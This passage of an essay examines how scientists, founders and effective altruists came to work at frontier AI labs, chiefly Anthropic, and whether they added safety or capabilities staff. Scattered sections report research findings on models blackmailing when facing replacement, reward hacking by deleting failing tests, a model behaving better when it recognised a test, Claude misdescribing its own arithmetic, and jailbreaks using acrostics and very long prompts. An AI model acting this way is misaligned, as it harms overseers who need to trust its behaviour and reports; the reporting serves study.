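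Lindsey is the only one of the four with a doctorate in neuroscience proper. He studied mathematics and computer science at Stanford, then went to Columbia, where he modeled how changes in the connections between neurons produce learning. The Krell Institute dates his doctoral fellowship to 2019–2023, and he joined Anthropic in about spring 2024. His website also lists work on neuromotor interfaces at Meta and on deep learning hardware at Cerebras Systems. He could very likely have found a technical job in AI without Anthropic, though perhaps not one in interpretability.

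In his profile *Jack Lindsey*, Lindsey says he wants to understand models to make them more reliable and better aligned with human values. That describes the purpose of his current work, but when his father asked how he got into it, he gave scientific reasons.

Batson has a doctorate in mathematics from MIT and spent seven years in biology, doing "the computer parts". According to the introduction to his Stanford lecture *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, he worked on genomics and microscopy at the Chan Zuckerberg Biohub, a research institute. He says interpretability feels like biology because the researcher runs experiments on a complicated thing that nobody designed piece by piece.

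Batson said in a quick-fire interview round that he would be a massage therapist if he weren't working on AI. The answer was more than a joke, because he had studied massage on a sabbatical before he joined Anthropic. He added that he would try to get away from computers permanently if they were not so interesting at the moment. That suggests he went into AI research out of interest, and another company might have attracted him too. When his interviewer remarked on how unworried he seemed for somebody at Anthropic, Batson said that understanding the models better had made him less worried.

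Adam Jermyn is the clearest case of a researcher who moved because of safety concerns. He earned a physics degree at Caltech and a doctorate in astronomy at Cambridge. According to the Simons Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, Ph.D*, he was a research fellow at its Flatiron Institute from 2019 to 2022, where he worked on computational tools for studying how stars evolve. He then became an independent researcher on interpretability, safety and existential risk. Jermyn writes on his website that he works on AI safety because he thinks advanced AI will soon transform the world and wants to make sure this goes well.

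He doesn't mention Anthropic there, so he probably wrote it before he joined, and his actions fit what he wrote. In February 2023 Jermyn posted a series on LessWrong about the safety of models that predict text, including how to make alignment easier. The Hertz Foundation's *Adam Jermyn, PhD* lists him at Anthropic. He seems to have left astrophysics because of the safety argument, and to have been an independent safety researcher before he joined Anthropic, a frontier lab.

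### A rhyme chosen before the line

Lindsey and Batson have both described a poetry experiment, published by Anthropic in 2025, that tested whether a language model looks ahead as it writes. People had often argued that it does not, because it produces one token at a time. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test because the second line has to make sense and also end on the right sound.

Batson's team gave one of Anthropic's smaller models the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The team found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. Batson had expected it to build the line word by word and find a rhyme only at the end.

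They then changed those features, much as a neuroscientist might suppress or stimulate part of a brain. When they switched off "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". When they inserted "green", it wrote a line ending in "green". In *Josh Batson on Understanding How and Why AI Works* (Frazier, Batson and Patja, 2025), Batson says the rabbit feature influenced the direction of the whole line.

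The interventions make this convincing for the couplet, because if the early activity had been a by-product, changing it should not have changed the line so neatly. But Batson calls the couplet one small and rather silly example. It doesn't show how far ahead a model plans when it writes a large computer program, which is what he would most like to know.

A more recent paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, borrowed a theory as well as methods from neuroscience. Its 16 authors, listed in slides by Liang (2026), include Lindsey and Batson. Global workspace theory holds that most of the brain's processing is unconscious, and that a person becomes conscious of something when the brain makes it widely available to many processes at once. The person can then talk about it, hold it in mind and reason with it.

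Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They used the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a calculation changes when each input changes slightly. They reported a small set of internal representations that the model can put into words, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. According to Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026), Claude uses this workspace to hold and manipulate ideas without writing them down.

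The finding concerns access to information and does not show that Claude feels anything. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer that reproduces a small example on an open model, adds that the finding doesn't show that Claude feels nothing, either. Anthropic published *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* with the paper. It invited commentators including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who wrote *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They are well placed to judge the comparison because they helped develop the theory. But Anthropic chose them, and its researchers had drawn on their work, so their commentary can't replace a test by a team with no connection to them or Anthropic.

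### Posts that few other companies offered

When Bricken joined Anthropic, the interpretability team had five people, and very few researchers anywhere had experience in the field. If he had turned the job down, it might well have stayed empty for some time. A physicist who takes a job in reinforcement learning, by contrast, competes with engineers whom any frontier lab might hire. People who went into interpretability, at least in the early years, were therefore less likely to take a job that another qualified person would have filled.

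The small number of employers also had an opposite effect, because an interpretability researcher rejected in 2023 had few other frontier labs to try and might have gone back to a university. This didn't matter much while hardly any candidates were rejected. The field has since grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds, so newcomers are now more likely to displace somebody.

Even at the start, Anthropic was not the only possible employer for interpretability researchers. One of its job adverts lists interpretability among the research its team had begun before the company existed. But a safety-branded lab had a particular reason to pay for more of it. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* presents the work as an answer to a "fundamental problem for AI safety", which is that nobody understands how large language models work.

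Batson and Lindsey, like Yao, probably wouldn't be counted among people who say they came for safety. But their jobs exist at least partly because their employer worries about AI, and might not exist without the safety argument.

The scientists also need engineers. Jermyn said in a comment on an Effective Altruism Forum post that *Scaling Monosemanticity*, his team's paper on features in a larger model, would have been completely impossible without research engineers. Good research engineers can usually work on many other things at a lab. Any that Anthropic moved over from training models left fewer people on capabilities work, and any extra ones it hired made the frontier workforce grow by more than the number of scientists.

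### Whether interpretability staff count as capabilities staff

The main argument for counting them as capabilities staff is that a machine is easier to improve once people know how it works. Batson partly accepts this, and told Frazier that looking inside models might show researchers how to make them better as well as safer.

Lindsey's work may be an example. Anthropic has started monitoring a model's internal activity during training and flagging anything worrying. Neurons associated with guilt or shame have proved useful for this because they become active when the model does something it represents as bad. Labs look for faults such as reward hacking, in which a model asked to write code cheats to pass the tests, for instance by deleting the test it fails. A developer who catches this gets a model that is both more honest and better at programming.

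Companies that sell interpretability are more enthusiastic about this use. In Sequoia Capital's *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, the startup Goodfire presents its tools as a way to design a network instead of just growing it from data. A job advert from a company that builds models for biology, *Member of Technical Staff, Mechanistic Interpretability*, describes the work as critical to "model development itself". An investor's podcast and a job advert are weak evidence that the methods improve models, but they show that employers now want these skills for reasons other than safety. A neuroscientist who moves today therefore depends less on labs that brand themselves around safety than Bricken did.

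The reply is that interpretability has mostly explained abilities that models already had, and that some of its findings help safety much more than capabilities. Batson's team traced what happened when a prompt hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. The model assembled the word from its letters while its features for bombs were still inactive, so it began to give instructions before it refused. This led the team to give models more practice at stopping partway through an answer, which makes them harder to misuse but not much better at ordinary work.

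Researchers would also struggle to get some of this information any other way. When Claude added 36 and 59, one pathway found the last digit while others estimated the size of the answer. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described carrying the one, the method taught in school. This explanation was plausible but wrong, and the researchers knew that only because they had examined the model's internal workings.

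Lindsey describes a more serious case, in which an earlier Claude model contained neurons that signalled that a situation looked like a test. When his colleagues switched them off, the model misbehaved more often, so its good behaviour in testing had made it look safer than it was. Such a finding gives a lab a reason to delay a release, but no new ability to sell.

The reply seems stronger for now. It is reasonable to count these researchers mainly as safety staff, though some of what they learn will improve the product. That could change if developers come to rely on interpretability to design their training. But interpretability may never become powerful enough for that, since Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, one of the field's founders, no longer sees a path to understanding models deeply and reliably.

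Their effect on capabilities also depends on what they would otherwise have done. Lindsey had already worked on hardware for deep learning, and a career in that field would probably have contributed to capabilities more directly than his work on audits. Jermyn would more likely have continued to study alignment on his own, so any contribution his work at Anthropic makes to capabilities is probably one he would not have made otherwise.

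## People who left development work, finance and other careers for AI

Scientists who moved into AI could keep using much of what they knew, and many would probably have found a technical job in the field eventually. People from charity, journalism or finance had less reason to end up there. Several of them can also name what they nearly did instead, which makes it easier to judge what they would have done otherwise than it is for most of the physicists.

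### Three founders with other plans

Tom Brown had worked at start-ups and wanted to help with AI safety, but he didn't think he was good enough at mathematics. In Anthropic's film of its founders, a speaker who is evidently Brown recalls asking for advice in 2016. Some people told him he would need to be extremely good at decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Others doubted that powerful AI was coming at all. He was undecided for about six months, with another start-up as one option, and then wrote to OpenAI. People there told him he could help with safety by doing engineering, which he says is basically why he joined.

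Brown's engineering turned out to be capabilities work. He helped build the efficient Transformer used in the scaling research, and then helped spread GPT-3's training across many processors. Without the safety argument, he would most likely have stayed with start-ups for at least a few more years, so safety concerns seem to have brought frontier AI an engineer who made its models more powerful.

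The evidence for this is what Brown recalled eight years later in a film by a company that markets itself on safety, though the story is more believable because it is specific and not very flattering. A stronger reason for doubt is that an engineer with his skills might have joined an AI company anyway once language models became successful. He also worked at Google Brain for a time, so he could get an AI job at a company with no special reputation for safety.

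Daniela Amodei had worked for nonprofits and in international development, where she felt she lacked the skills to help people properly. She went to Stripe to learn them and stayed for about five and a half years, expecting to return to development. When she was ready to leave, she considered public health, other technology companies and, very briefly, politics. OpenAI appealed to her because it was a nonprofit with a big mission and good people who seemed "a little bit of a mess". Her brother and several friends from Stripe already worked there.

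In this account she says she believed in AI's potential, but doesn't mention being afraid of it. She could realistically have gone into public health or to another technology company instead, and nothing she says makes one much more likely than the other. At OpenAI she managed technical teams, including the one responsible for scaling, and did some policy work. After GPT-3 she suggested that the company set up a trust and safety team, as she had done at Stripe, to deal with product misuse. A manager is hard to classify as either safety or capabilities staff, but she probably made both kinds of researcher more productive.

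Jack Clark was a reporter at Bloomberg. In 2014 he was drawing graphs of how quickly computers were improving at recognising images, and editors thought he was mad. In 2015 Bloomberg turned down his idea for a story about Nvidia, which made a type of chip that AI papers had started to mention. The next year he offered to stay if Bloomberg made him a full-time AI reporter and doubled his salary, knowing it would refuse. He resigned the next morning. He still has emails from people who told him he was making the worst mistake of his life.

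Clark left journalism because he had been reading AI papers at work and at home, including Dario Amodei's from Baidu, and thought something extraordinary was happening. Like Kaplan, he believed in AI before there was any record of him fearing it. He could have kept reporting on the subject, perhaps for a publication that took it more seriously. He worked on policy at OpenAI, so his move had little direct effect on how fast the models improved.

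### Nicholas Joseph's summer at GiveWell

Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, would be the clearest example of someone who left global poverty work to make AI more capable, but he did that work only briefly. According to *Nicholas Joseph*, a third-party profile on The Org, he spent the summer of 2016 as a research analyst at GiveWell, studying global health and economic programmes. GiveWell looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, mainly in poor countries. He graduated from Harvard in computer science in 2017 and that December joined Vicarious, an AI company, where he trained neural networks to process images. He moved to OpenAI in May 2020 and to Anthropic in January 2021.

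He might have made a career at GiveWell, whose advertisement for the summer posts mentioned a possible full-time job after graduation (GiveWell, 2015). But he was working in AI within months of finishing his degree, more than two years before he joined a frontier lab, so global health lost at most a promising graduate. By 2020, his most likely alternative was more work on robots.

A machine-written summary of Y Combinator's interview with Joseph, *Anthropic Head of Pretraining on Scaling Laws, Compute, and the Future* (2025), describes his path from economics and concerns about AI safety, and links GiveWell to early thinking about the subject. If the summary is right, he may have encountered the argument about AI that summer among people who evaluated malaria charities. This is plausible because Open Philanthropy grew out of GiveWell, and Karnofsky had asked Kaplan that May how to recruit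 physicists.

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Joseph said he had spent years in robotics trying to get a machine to locate an object, pick it up and drop it in a box. At OpenAI he trained models to write code, which felt "shockingly easy" because hardly anyone had tried. He guessed that only tens of people were working on large language models in 2021, and thousands by 2024. If the field had 50 people in 2021 and 5,000 in 2024, one more person would have enlarged it by 2% in 2021 and by 0.02% in 2024. At Anthropic, Brown taught him how to distribute training across processors, starting with an eight-hour session in which Joseph watched him write the code. By the time of the interview, Joseph managed more than 40 people.

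The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked Joseph about the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz's view that people who fear AI shouldn't take jobs that advance it. Joseph conceded that such work may speed up AI, but said safety research needs capable models. He gave the example of a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's researchers found they could defeat the safeguards by filling a very long prompt with examples, and they could test this only on a model able to read prompts that long.

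Joseph was also reassured when Ethan Perez, one of the leaders of safety research at Anthropic, and most of his team spent two weeks on an urgent research problem before the launch of Claude 3 Opus. They had been hired to make AI safer but were helping to finish a more capable model. To Joseph, this showed that the safety staff wanted the company to stay at the frontier.

Joseph's main argument is a thought experiment in which Anthropic dissolves and all its staff join its competitors. He doubts that the competitors would slow down. That may be true, but it assumes the staff would stay in frontier AI, which is uncertain for someone who came because of safety. Brown might have gone back to start-ups. Joseph also says that people and time were Anthropic's main bottlenecks in 2024. If skilled people were that scarce, a lab could not easily have replaced one with someone as good.

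### Neel Nanda and the offer from Jane Street

Of these people, Neel Nanda came closest to a different career. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), an essay by a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), includes his account. Nanda discovered effective altruism at 14 through a novel-length Harry Potter fan fiction about rational thinking, and later made friends in the movement's student group at Cambridge. He still expected to go into finance and thought AI safety was weird and vague.

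In his second year, an adviser at 80,000 Hours persuaded him on a call that he didn't need to be certain about a career in AI safety before trying it. The adviser also introduced him to people doing the work, some of whom he already knew but had never thought to ask about it. He planned to take a master's degree after graduating in 2020, but the pandemic made that unappealing. He nearly accepted a full-time job at the trading firm Jane Street, then decided he was being too cautious and spent a year on three internships in AI safety.

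Nanda now thinks his first internship, doing theoretical work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had no useful impact. The second, at DeepMind, showed him that AI safety could be an ordinary career with skills he could learn. The third, at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, went less well because he worked remotely from eight time zones away. Anthropic then offered him a job, and Olah introduced him to interpretability, which suited him so well that he was unlikely to leave the field.

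Nanda had an offer from Jane Street and would probably have become a trader if not for the safety argument, so he looks like a net addition to frontier AI, and he does safety work. If Jane Street hires everyone good enough, as Kuhn says, finance lost one person without replacing him. Charities may also have lost donations, because effective altruism has long encouraged its well-paid members to give away much of their income, though Nanda does not say that he planned to.

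The pandemic and one phone call influenced his career a good deal. A student with the same beliefs in 2018 might have taken the master's degree and then the job in finance.

### Karnofsky and Kidd change causes in stages

Holden Karnofsky moved from global health to AI gradually. He co-founded GiveWell, then ran Open Philanthropy, where he spent years funding work on both subjects before he took a job at an AI company. A profile by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center says that Open Philanthropy has been one of the largest funders of work to reduce AI risk since 2015. The organization has also funded research on hepatitis B cures, flu and syphilis vaccines, and genetic methods of controlling malaria, as well as campaigns for farm animals.

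According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he works at Anthropic on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards models need as they become more dangerous. This is safety work, and he would probably otherwise have kept funding safety from outside. His move added one person to a frontier lab but hardly changed how much of his time went to AI.

In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky argues that a frontier company can reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that its competitors might copy. He told Wiblin that some competitors would be delighted if Anthropic pulled out, partly because it would help them recruit people who want to work at the frontier. That seems right about those people, but it applies less to staff like Karnofsky, who might go back to a foundation.

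Others have since followed him from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) said he would help design Claude's character and the document that describes it.

Ryan Kidd changed cause several times as a student. During a physics doctorate at the University of Queensland, he helped run the effective altruism group and was a climate activist. He then modelled nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause after a nuclear war. *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, later convinced him that AI was the most pressing of them. Two research institutes turned him down. He now leads MATS, a programme that trains newcomers in AI safety.

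His account, in the same essay as Nanda's, combines his own ranking of his influences with a summary written by Claude. He ranks the student group first and the book second. Without them, he would probably have stayed in physics or worked on climate change or nuclear war, and nothing in his account suggests he would have joined an AI lab. He doesn't work at one now, so he affects the frontier workforce only through the people he trains.

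### How effective altruism came to favour AI

Kidd learned in his student group to compare causes by their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Effective altruists sometimes write this as a product:

**good done per extra worker = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more workers) × (% more workers per extra worker)**

The three factors on the right are importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. Suppose that 10 million people work on global health and 1,000 on AI safety. One more person enlarges the global health workforce by 0.00001% and the AI safety workforce by 0.1%, or 10,000 times as much. AI safety would then be the better choice unless importance and tractability together favoured global health by more than 10,000 to one, which anyone who thinks AI could kill everyone will find hard to believe.

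People who followed this reasoning first moved from local charities to fighting malaria, because money goes further in poor countries, and some of them later moved to AI.

Tractability is the weakest part of the estimate. GiveWell can use trials of bed nets and medicines, but nobody can run a trial of preventing an AI catastrophe. If nobody knows how to make AI safer, tractability is close to zero. If a newcomer mostly speeds AI up, it is negative, and larger stakes make the move worse. The case for moving from global health into pretraining therefore depends entirely on the work reducing risk overall.

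AI safety has also become less neglected. In his 2024 interview, Joseph still argued that the stakes were enormous and the workforce small, but he estimated that it numbered in the thousands, perhaps the tens of thousands. If 10,000 people work on AI safety, the advantage in the example falls from 10,000 to 1,000.

Funding has helped shift attention to AI. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team, which tries to bring more people into work on catastrophic risks, now focuses mostly on AI. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports that the team gave away more than $150 million in 2025 and had 11 staff, a third of the foundation's AI grantmakers. The team's grantees include 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism and student groups, all of which many young people consult about doing good. Advisers paid from a budget for AI risk have some reason to talk about AI, even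 if nobody asks them to.

The movement still works on global health. GiveWell's recommendations direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it was hiring again in the summer of 2026, according to its job advert *Research Analyst*. The new analysts will check the models behind its grants.

People may now be less likely to come to AI safety through other causes. According to the Coefficient Giving essay, many more people in the field arrived through effective altruism before 2023, whereas newcomers now more often encounter AI safety directly. This is an impression rather than a count. If it is right, fewer recruits have an earlier cause to leave, and their alternative is more likely to be an ordinary software job than a post at a malaria charity. Some of those software jobs would be at frontier labs, so the share of recruits who would otherwise have stayed out of AI may be falling.

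### What 329 people said had influenced them

In 2023 Open Philanthropy surveyed 329 people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included staff at AI labs and at technical and policy organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. Open Philanthropy asked them to list, without prompting, the four most important influences on their current career path, which could be anything, including a partner or "inherent curiosity".

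Sixty per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups were named most often, by 82 people (25%). Sixty-six (20%) named 80,000 Hours, and 38 (12%) named the movement's EA Global and EAGx conferences. The writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on the dangers of AI, were named by 37. Fourteen named Peter Singer, a philosopher best known for his arguments about poverty and animals, which fits the idea that some people came to AI through other causes.

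The essay warns that the foundation found its respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through organisations that do capacity-building. This could greatly inflate the share who named a funded programme. If half the respondents came through such organisations and 90% of them named one, compared with 30% of the rest, the survey would report 60%, twice the figure for people found in other ways. Respondents also knew that the foundation was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. The answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022, so the essay advises against treating them as current.

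Another problem is that an influence someone ranks as important may have changed very little. Catherine Brewer, who now makes grants in AI governance for Coefficient Giving, first read about effective charities, then argued with friends at Oxford who worried about AI. Brewer credits those friends with a head start of perhaps six months in taking AI safety seriously. Julian Hazell, a colleague, says a grant and a fellowship made him useful much faster, but that he would probably have entered the field regardless. Both could truthfully list these influences among their top four, yet neither would count as a net addition to the field because of them.

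The published results also don't separate safety staff from capabilities staff, or people who left a career from students who hadn't started one. The essay's nine longer stories, which the author calls partly cherry-picked, suggest that students were common. All nine people had encountered effective altruism or worries about AI by the time they left university. The survey is decent evidence that student groups and career advice influenced many people who now work on catastrophic risks, but it cannot show how many of them would otherwise have stayed out of frontier AI.

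### The cost to the causes they left

A commenter on the essay objects that the movement ignores what people are already good at. They see no reason why someone with a decade's experience feeding the homeless, or a background in public health, should work on AI safety. They report meeting dozens of people who seemed to be under pressure to switch to the field regardless of their skills or interests.

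Another commenter, who appears to work for the recruitment charity Kairos, replies that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters, policy researchers and people who can run an organisation. The commenter mentions two doctors with strong public health backgrounds who now do exceptional work on AI risk. The commenter accepts that some people should stay where they are, and says that Kairos has worded rejection emails to nudge them towards other options, but argues that capable people often hold back because they underrate themselves, and that the danger is urgent enough for many to drop what they are doing.

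The success of two doctors doesn't show how many others switched and did worse. The reply is convincing about which skills AI safety can use, but it leaves out how much the other cause loses when someone leaves, which depends on who replaces them.

A charity with money for ten posts will usually refill any that become vacant, so when someone leaves, it loses the difference between what that person contributed and what the replacement contributes. This difference is small for a summer analyst, but for someone who has spent ten years learning how a city's shelters work, it may be most of what they contributed.

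The objection is therefore strongest against recruiting experienced people, but few of the people here had much experience in the cause they left. Joseph had spent one summer on global poverty. Daniela Amodei had left development more than five years before she joined OpenAI, so the field lost only the chance that she would return. Karnofsky is the main exception, but the organisation he left has kept growing without him. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* now argues for a similar move within AI safety, saying that many recent hires at research organisations would do more good by recruiting others. Buck Shlegeris, who runs one of those organisations, Redwood Research, says he doesn't know how many of them could do it.

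For global health, the loss of money may matter more than the loss of staff. If a good malaria charity saves a life for $5,000, the $150 million that the capacity-building team spent in 2025 could have saved 30,000 people. That is close to an upper limit, because the foundation might have spent the money on pandemics or farm animals instead, and the best charities can save only a limited number of lives at that price. By effective altruism's own standard, the programmes that bring people into AI have to do more good than saving those lives would have done to justify the money.

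## Anthropic's hiring of people with no machine-learning experience

About half of Anthropic's technical staff had no prior experience of machine learning, and about half have doctorates, according to the company's current careers page, *Shape how AI meets the world*. These figures cover the whole technical workforce, whereas personal histories cover perhaps two dozen people, most of whom have had successful careers.

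Even if half of the people who build Claude came from outside the field, that share alone would not show that Anthropic greatly enlarged the AI workforce, because a company that added almost nobody could have the same share.

### The same half, described the other way round

In July 2025, Anthropic wrote on its careers page, then titled *Join the team making AI safe*, that about half of its technical staff "had prior experience in ML". By March 2026 it was instead telling applicants that about half had none. The proportion is the same, but a nervous applicant will find the newer wording more encouraging.

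On the older page, Anthropic warned that some roles called for machine-learning experience, although many technical staff had arrived with none. It also dropped that warning from the newer page, where it tells applicants that it cares about "what you can do, not where you learned to do it". Both pages are meant to attract applications, so neither is a careful measurement. Anthropic doesn't give the number of staff behind the figure or define "experience".

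When Anthropic had 24 technical staff, an employee counted 12 with doctorates: nine in physics, two in philosophy, one in biology and none in machine learning. Anthropic has grown enormously since then, but the share with doctorates is still given as "about half". The mix may have held steady, or nobody may have counted again. The early count seems to be the only public breakdown by discipline, and the company was then too small for it to be a good guide to the present staff.

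### What the half might consist of

Half of Anthropic's technical staff have doctorates and half joined without machine-learning experience, but these two groups could overlap completely or not at all. Scientists who were new to the field could therefore make up anywhere from none of the technical staff to half of it. Complete overlap would mean that Anthropic still has many scientists from other fields, as it did when it had 24 technical staff. If there is no overlap, every newcomer to machine learning is an engineer without a doctorate.

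Researchers and engineers at Anthropic share the title Member of Technical Staff. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* listed vacancies for software engineers to work on a research data platform and on sandboxing, which means running code in a sealed-off environment where it can do no harm. It also listed a vacancy for an engineer to write low-level code for TPUs, a type of AI chip designed by Google. Someone could do some of these jobs well without having trained a neural network. The work can still be capabilities work, since faster code on the chips makes training cheaper. But an engineer who moves from a cloud company's servers to Anthropic's is still doing mostly the same kind of work.

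The people Anthropic hired without machine-learning experience might have gained it elsewhere if Anthropic had not hired them. Yao, a black-hole theorist who joined Anthropic from a Berkeley postdoc, would count among the half without such experience, but he had decided to work on AI before he chose an employer.

How much Anthropic's hiring enlarged the field also depends on when it hired. In 2021, when Joseph guessed that only tens of people worked on large language models, an engineer who turned Anthropic down would probably have stayed in ordinary software. By 2026, the same engineer could choose between several frontier labs and many companies that build products on their models. Even if the share of recruits without machine-learning experience stayed at 50% for those five years, the number of people Anthropic added to the field per hire could have fallen sharply.

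The table applies three sets of made-up assumptions to a lab with 1,000 technical staff, half of whom had no machine-learning experience. The third column uses Todd's range of 0.2 to 0.8 extra jobs for each person who enters a field.

| Staff without experience | Would have stayed out of frontier AI but for the lab | Extra jobs per person | Net addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 80%, or 400 people | 0.8 | 320 |
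| 500 | 30%, or 150 people | 0.5 | 75 |
| 500 | 5%, or 25 people | 0.2 | 5 |

The careers page gives no basis for choosing between the rows. The true figure could exceed the one in the first row, because some of the *experienced* half may have come from universities or companies far from the frontier and would otherwise have stayed there.

Many of the experienced recruits, however, probably came from rival labs. The venture capital firm SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and for DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to one (Fortune, 2025). These moves shifted people already working in AI from one lab to another, though the ratios don't show how many people moved.

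### What applicants have to show

Anthropic began recruiting outsiders early, and looked for them among effective altruists. In November 2021 an employee posted *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on the Effective Altruism Forum, explaining that the company was short of "aligned engineering talent", apparently meaning excellent engineers who also cared about safety. GPT-3 had given safety researchers a real system to experiment on, but the experiments needed custom software that ran to hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines of code. Few people in AI safety had learned to work on software of that kind. All of Anthropic's engineers had been great software engineers before they moved into safety.

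The post said readers should be able to add a feature to a major machine-learning library, or fix a serious bug in one, with a few weeks' work, and should have thoughtful views about AI and the future. One reader, a software developer who knew almost no machine learning, asked how far he was from meeting that standard. The employee replied that someone who already knew the mathematics would need the equivalent of a few months of full-time study. The developer asked some friends about it, and one of them decided to apply.

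That friend might have been a net addition if he got the job. Another reader asked why Anthropic needed engineers who shared its concerns at all, since talented people who didn't would surely want to work there too. Yao's career suggests the reader was right that such people would apply.

Anthropic's entry requirements vary widely between jobs. A 2024 research engineering advert included machine-learning research in a list of things that candidates "need not have". *Research Scientist*, an advert from the same year, required at least one machine-learning project in which the candidate had played a major role. Anthropic has asked for more in pretraining, the most direct kind of capabilities work. Its *Research Engineer, Pre-training* advert lists a master's degree or doctorate in computer science, machine learning or a related field, and familiarity with large-scale machine learning.

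This suggests that recruits with no machine-learning experience are less likely to start in pretraining than in infrastructure or security. The evidence is weak, because companies often hire people who don't meet every requirement in an advert, and the same advert's standard text allows a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The pretraining job paid $340,000 to $425,000 a year before equity, so it would have appealed to many engineers who had never worried about AI.

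Candidates for technical jobs write code live and may look things up. Interviewers also ask what motivates them. Exponent's *Deconstructing interviews at AI companies* claims that candidates most often fail in a "culture fit" round based on AI ethics and safety. Exponent sells interview coaching, so it has a reason to exaggerate the round's importance, but it says that Anthropic engineers contributed to its guide. If the claim is right, most of the people Anthropic hires can at least talk sensibly about the risks of AI, though they may have learned to do so shortly before the interview.

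Application essays are less useful as evidence of motive than they might seem, because an applicant who wanted the job for the salary would know to write about safety. Anthropic tells applicants that the mission is "what we're all here for" and that it settles the company's decisions. *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process* encourages candidates to ask Claude what Anthropic values in applicants, though it forbids them to have Claude write their answers.

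### From the residency to the Fellows Program

Anthropic has also trained people from outside machine learning. It wrote in *Resident*, an advert that was online in April 2024, that many excellent candidates "presently work in other fields" and could have a large impact if they moved into machine learning. Residents spent 6 to 12 months with mentors at the company. They needed to know Python, linear algebra, calculus and the basics of deep learning, and to have significant experience in research or software. Bricken, the Harvard student who had worked on proteins, joined Anthropic as a resident.

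The residency is the clearest sign that Anthropic set out to bring people from other fields into machine learning. The company wanted residents who cared about making AI safe, but it didn't restrict them to safety work. It also wanted them to be curious about scaling laws as well as interpretability and human feedback.

The Anthropic Fellows Program began with a narrower purpose. For the first cohort, in March 2025, Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 people, match each with a mentor and have them do safety research for six months. It mainly wanted mid-career technical people who were interested in safety but unsure how to move into it. Fellows were not employees, and each was supposed to finish with a research paper.

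Anthropic said that applicants for the October 2025 cohort did not need experience in machine learning or safety, but had to be motivated by reducing catastrophic risks and interested in a full-time job at the company. They took a 90-minute Python test, then a 55-minute coding interview that involved no machine learning. Those who passed had a 15-minute discussion of research ideas and a five-hour take-home project. A good programmer from another field could pass the first two stages without special preparation.

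Fellows in that cohort earned $2,100 a week for two months, with a possible extension of four more. For the cohorts of May and July 2026, Anthropic raised this to $3,850 a week for four months, plus about $15,000 a month for computing. Four months' pay is about $67,000, roughly what new physics PhDs from the classes of 2021 and 2022 earned in a year in potentially permanent academic jobs. A physicist could now apply mainly for the money, while also finding the safety research interesting.

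Some scientists who came to Anthropic from outside machine learning are now training new researchers. Lindsey helped mentor two fellows who built open-source tools for tracing the steps a language model takes to reach an answer, and Bricken is on the list of possible mentors for 2026.

Most of the work Anthropic lists is clearly safety work. In one project, fellows showed that a model with a preference for owls could pass that preference to another model through training data made up only of number sequences. This happened even when the data was carefully filtered, but only when both models came from the same base model. A dangerous tendency might spread in the same way. Other fellows put 16 leading models into simulated companies where they could send emails. Some of the models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals.

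Security projects are harder to classify. Fellows built AI agents that found $4.6 million worth of weaknesses in contracts stored as code on blockchains. The work was a warning that automated theft could be profitable, but it also showed roughly how to do it.

In April 2026 the programme expanded beyond safety, and Anthropic (2026) advertised five streams of work: safety, security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and social effects. Fellows in the reinforcement-learning stream might create training tasks to improve Claude "at capabilities that are within your domain of expertise". A physicist who did this would be making Claude better at physics. The stream also includes tasks related to safety, but part of it is capabilities work. The programme's stated purpose also changed, from speeding up AI safety research and developing research talent in the advert for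 the May and July cohorts to developing "AI research and engineering talent" in the April advert.

### What became of the fellows

According to Anthropic, more than 200 people had taken part in the fellowship by the autumn of 2026, and over 65% of them had published work from it. Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts had joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. That would be at least 70 people if all 200 had finished, but some may still have been in the programme.

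The company's earlier figures are for job offers, which not everybody accepts. Over 40% of fellows received offers according to the advert for May and July, and 25% to 50%, depending on the cohort, according to the one from April. These figures are broadly consistent with the latest one. Anthropic adds that it helped many more fellows into full-time safety work elsewhere but doesn't say how many.

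The hiring of about 70 people into safety work is better evidence than the careers page, because Anthropic selected them partly for their concern about catastrophic risk and told them they needed no background in the field. But it doesn't show that they would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Anthropic has also never published the share of fellows who had no experience, and it lists previous machine-learning research among the things that strong candidates may have.

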